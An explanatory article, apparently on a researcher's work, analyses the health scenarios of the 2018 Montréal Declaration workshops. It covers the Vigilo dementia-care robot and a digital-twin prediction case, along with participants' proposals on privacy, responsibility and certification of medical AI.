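Vigilo monitors the progress of Soline's dementia, prepares her pills and can hold a conversation with her. It also regularly sends her family predictions about her health. In the version on the Montréal Declaration website, relatives can check all interactions and data at any time, which reassures them. Soline wants to stay at home, and her staying there also helps the health system.

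Participants asked whether Soline wanted her family to know everything about her. Relatives may need to know if she misses a dose, but they do not need to know what she told the robot about them. A better design could report the missed dose and keep her remarks private. Her dementia is a harder problem, because she might agree to share her data and later forget that she had, or no longer understand what the robot records. Someone would then have to decide for her, probably one of the relatives who receive the data.

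Participants also asked whether handing Soline's care to a robot relieved her family and medical staff of responsibility for it. Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable's *Rapport de la Déclaration de Montréal pour un développement responsable* (2018), the full report published that December, quotes a discussion group that considered Vigilo at the SAT on 13 March. The group was concerned about the separate, shared and "possibly conflicting" responsibilities of governments, health professionals, patients, companies, researchers and managers. Its examples did not include relatives.

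The omission matters in Soline's case. If Vigilo prepares the wrong pills, the manufacturer may have made the error, a nurse may have failed to check the box, and a daughter may have overlooked a warning on her phone. Each could reasonably have expected one of the others to be watching. Constant access to the data could make the daughter's position worse, since people might blame her for missing something she could have seen.

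Two proposals came out of these discussions. On 10 March, participants at a table in the Mordecai-Richler library in Montreal proposed certifying health robots and their tools in advance, partly to protect the public interest. Those at another table proposed that research programmes support open-source algorithms, which they expected to lower costs, increase transparency and encourage sharing. They saw this as a way to avoid discrimination between social groups and between regions. Open-source algorithms would help with only part of that problem, because a family would still have to pay for the robot and its maintenance.

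Neither proposal settles what Soline's relatives may see. The final Declaration's solidarity principle requires health systems that use AI to consider how important relationships with family and medical staff are to patients. Its privacy principle requires that people have intimate spaces free from surveillance and digital evaluation, and extensive control over their personal data. The first principle supports keeping the family involved, but the second counts against letting relatives read everything. The privacy rules do not cover people who can no longer control their data themselves.

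### Olivier's digital twins

The scenario about digital twins concerns Olivier, a healthy person. Health Canada has collected his data since 2023, including his medical history, genetic predispositions, daily steps, hours of sleep and public posts on social media. A fictional "global health cloud" run by the World Health Organization compares his data with everyone else's. The software uses clustering, which groups people with similar profiles without anyone defining the groups beforehand. Olivier has 126 "twins" in his group.

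In March 2025 Olivier gets a notification on his phone that one of his twins has been diagnosed with depression. The algorithm recommends that he seek preventive treatment at a mental health centre, work less than 40 hours a week and exercise more. He ignores the advice because he is working on a contract that matters for his career. Over the next few months he learns that 25 of his twins have received a similar diagnosis.

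The first notification looks premature. One case among 126 people is about 0.8%, well below the usual rate of depression in adults, so it gives Olivier almost no reason to seek treatment. Twenty-five cases, or about 20%, give him a much better reason, though most of his twins still have no diagnosis.

Participants at a table in the Benny library saw the danger of frightening people and asked that those who inform patients avoid being alarmist. Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable's analysis of the health discussions sets out the dilemma behind this request. Patients have a claim to a right to know because they need information to make their own decisions and give valid consent. But a duty to act for the patient's good may support a right not to know, especially when a prediction is alarming and uncertain. A patient can exercise the right not to know only before hearing the prediction, and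 the story doesn't mention Olivier being given that choice.

At another table, in the Père-Ambroise library, participants wanted algorithms to advise but never decide, because algorithms do not account for every aspect of a person. Olivier's algorithm already meets this condition, since he is free to ignore it. But advice can become harder to refuse when someone else acts on it. In the insurance scenario, Olivier's insurer uses his personal data to ask him to change his way of life, and participants had to consider whether he could refuse without suffering for it.

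Under the Declaration's principle of autonomy, nobody may develop or use AI systems to prescribe a particular way of life, whether directly or through binding forms of surveillance, evaluation or incentive. This rule would clearly apply if the insurer cancelled Olivier's cover. It is less clear whether a small discount for people who exercise would count as a binding incentive.

### Privacy and the demand for more humane care

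Responsibility was a priority at ten of the twelve health tables and privacy at nine, according to Déclaration de Montréal. Well-being was a priority at six, autonomy at five, knowledge and justice at four each, and democracy at one. The low figure for autonomy is surprising because the scenarios involved refusing medical advice and resisting an insurer. It may partly reflect how the analysts sorted the issues, since a patient's control over personal data can count as either privacy or autonomy.

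Participants worried about hacking, breakdowns and abuse, and about companies gaining access to health data. They also objected to the reuse of data for anything other than its original purpose. Many wanted patients to keep control of their data, and some insisted on ownership. At the February winter school, participants at one table proposed that people own their private data and share it under rules adopted by democratic vote. These two ideas could conflict, because an owner can normally refuse to share, while a majority could vote to make sharing compulsory.

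A deeper conflict was between participants' wish to protect their data and their wish for medicine that considers the whole person. They feared that AI would reduce patients to their biological data, weaken the relationship between doctor and patient, and leave people more isolated. Participants discussing the insurance scenario at the Du Boisé library asked how medical decisions could take account of a person's circumstances and choices as well as objective data. But an AI system can consider someone's work, family or state of mind only if it has information about them, so it would need more of the data that participants most wanted to protect.

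Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable recorded this as a dilemma between privacy and acting for the patient's good, and did not resolve it. One participant considered confidentiality a myth, because attempts to anonymize data had failed, and suggested that only algorithms should see the data. This would stop a curious employee from reading Olivier's file, but would not stop an insurer from using the algorithm's conclusions against him. More conventional suggestions included stricter controls for some uses of health data than for others, and an interactive electronic consent form.

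### Who checks the system

The health tables agreed on 46 proposals. Their preferences differed from those of the other tables, as the June report's figures show.

| Type of measure | Health tables proposing it (of 12) | Other tables proposing it (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal measures | 8 | 26 |
| Evaluation of AI, including certification | 8 | 10 |
| New or existing institutions | 7 | 19 |
| Training | 6 | 23 |
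| Codes of ethics or conduct | 4 | 11 |
| Research programmes | 4 | 5 |
| Professional frameworks and internal policies | 2 | 2 |
| Public participation | 1 | 12 |
| Digital tools | 1 | 5 |

Participants wanted some form of evaluation at two-thirds of the health tables, compared with fewer than a third of the other tables. They may have thought of it so readily because medicine already tests drugs and devices before they are sold. Participants at only one health table proposed public participation.

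They proposed evaluating medical algorithms and robots through an ethical certificate or label with several levels. Research, including studies with the public, would determine the criteria, which were to include transparency, safety and the tool's relevance. The government or independent bodies representing several groups would award the certificates, mainly to private companies. The proposal is fairly complete for a short workshop, but certification would protect Soline's privacy only if the criteria also covered privacy. A robot like Vigilo could be transparent, safe and useful and still report everything to the family.

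The Declaration's principle of prudence includes part of this idea. It requires AI systems to meet strict criteria for reliability, security and integrity before they go on the market, and requires the tests to be open to the relevant public authorities and stakeholders. It does not provide for a certificate or name a body to award one. The principle of equity supports shared algorithms and open data, which is close to the open-source proposal from the discussion of Vigilo, but it does not provide for the research funding that participants wanted.

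Certification takes place before a system is used. For systems already in use, participants relied mainly on human judgement, and most of those in the workshops wanted a person to make the final decision, including on a medical diagnosis. Some also asked whether doctors who constantly consulted expert systems would keep their own expertise, and how much they would trust it when the AI disagreed. The main difficulty in the hospital scenario is that a doctor who has rarely made a diagnosis without the algorithm may have the authority to overrule it but, unlike an experienced doctor, little basis for doing so. Déclaration de Montréal also noted that managers may want to automate decisions to raise productivity, which could further weaken human control.

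### The doctoral thesis and later career

Pascale Lehoux, who co-led the analysis group in which Voarino worked, held a chair on responsible innovation in health. Responsible innovation is the idea that people affected by a technology should help examine its aims and social effects while it is being developed. The health workshops took a similar approach by asking people about care robots and predictive medicine in advance. Voarino was familiar with this approach, having argued for early governance of brain stimulation devices in her master's thesis. The 2018 reports do not show which of the participants' views on medical AI she shared.

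The title, date, supervisors and conclusions of Voarino's doctoral thesis are unconfirmed. So are her later posts, any later publications on health, and any statements she has signed on AI governance or the risks of advanced AI.
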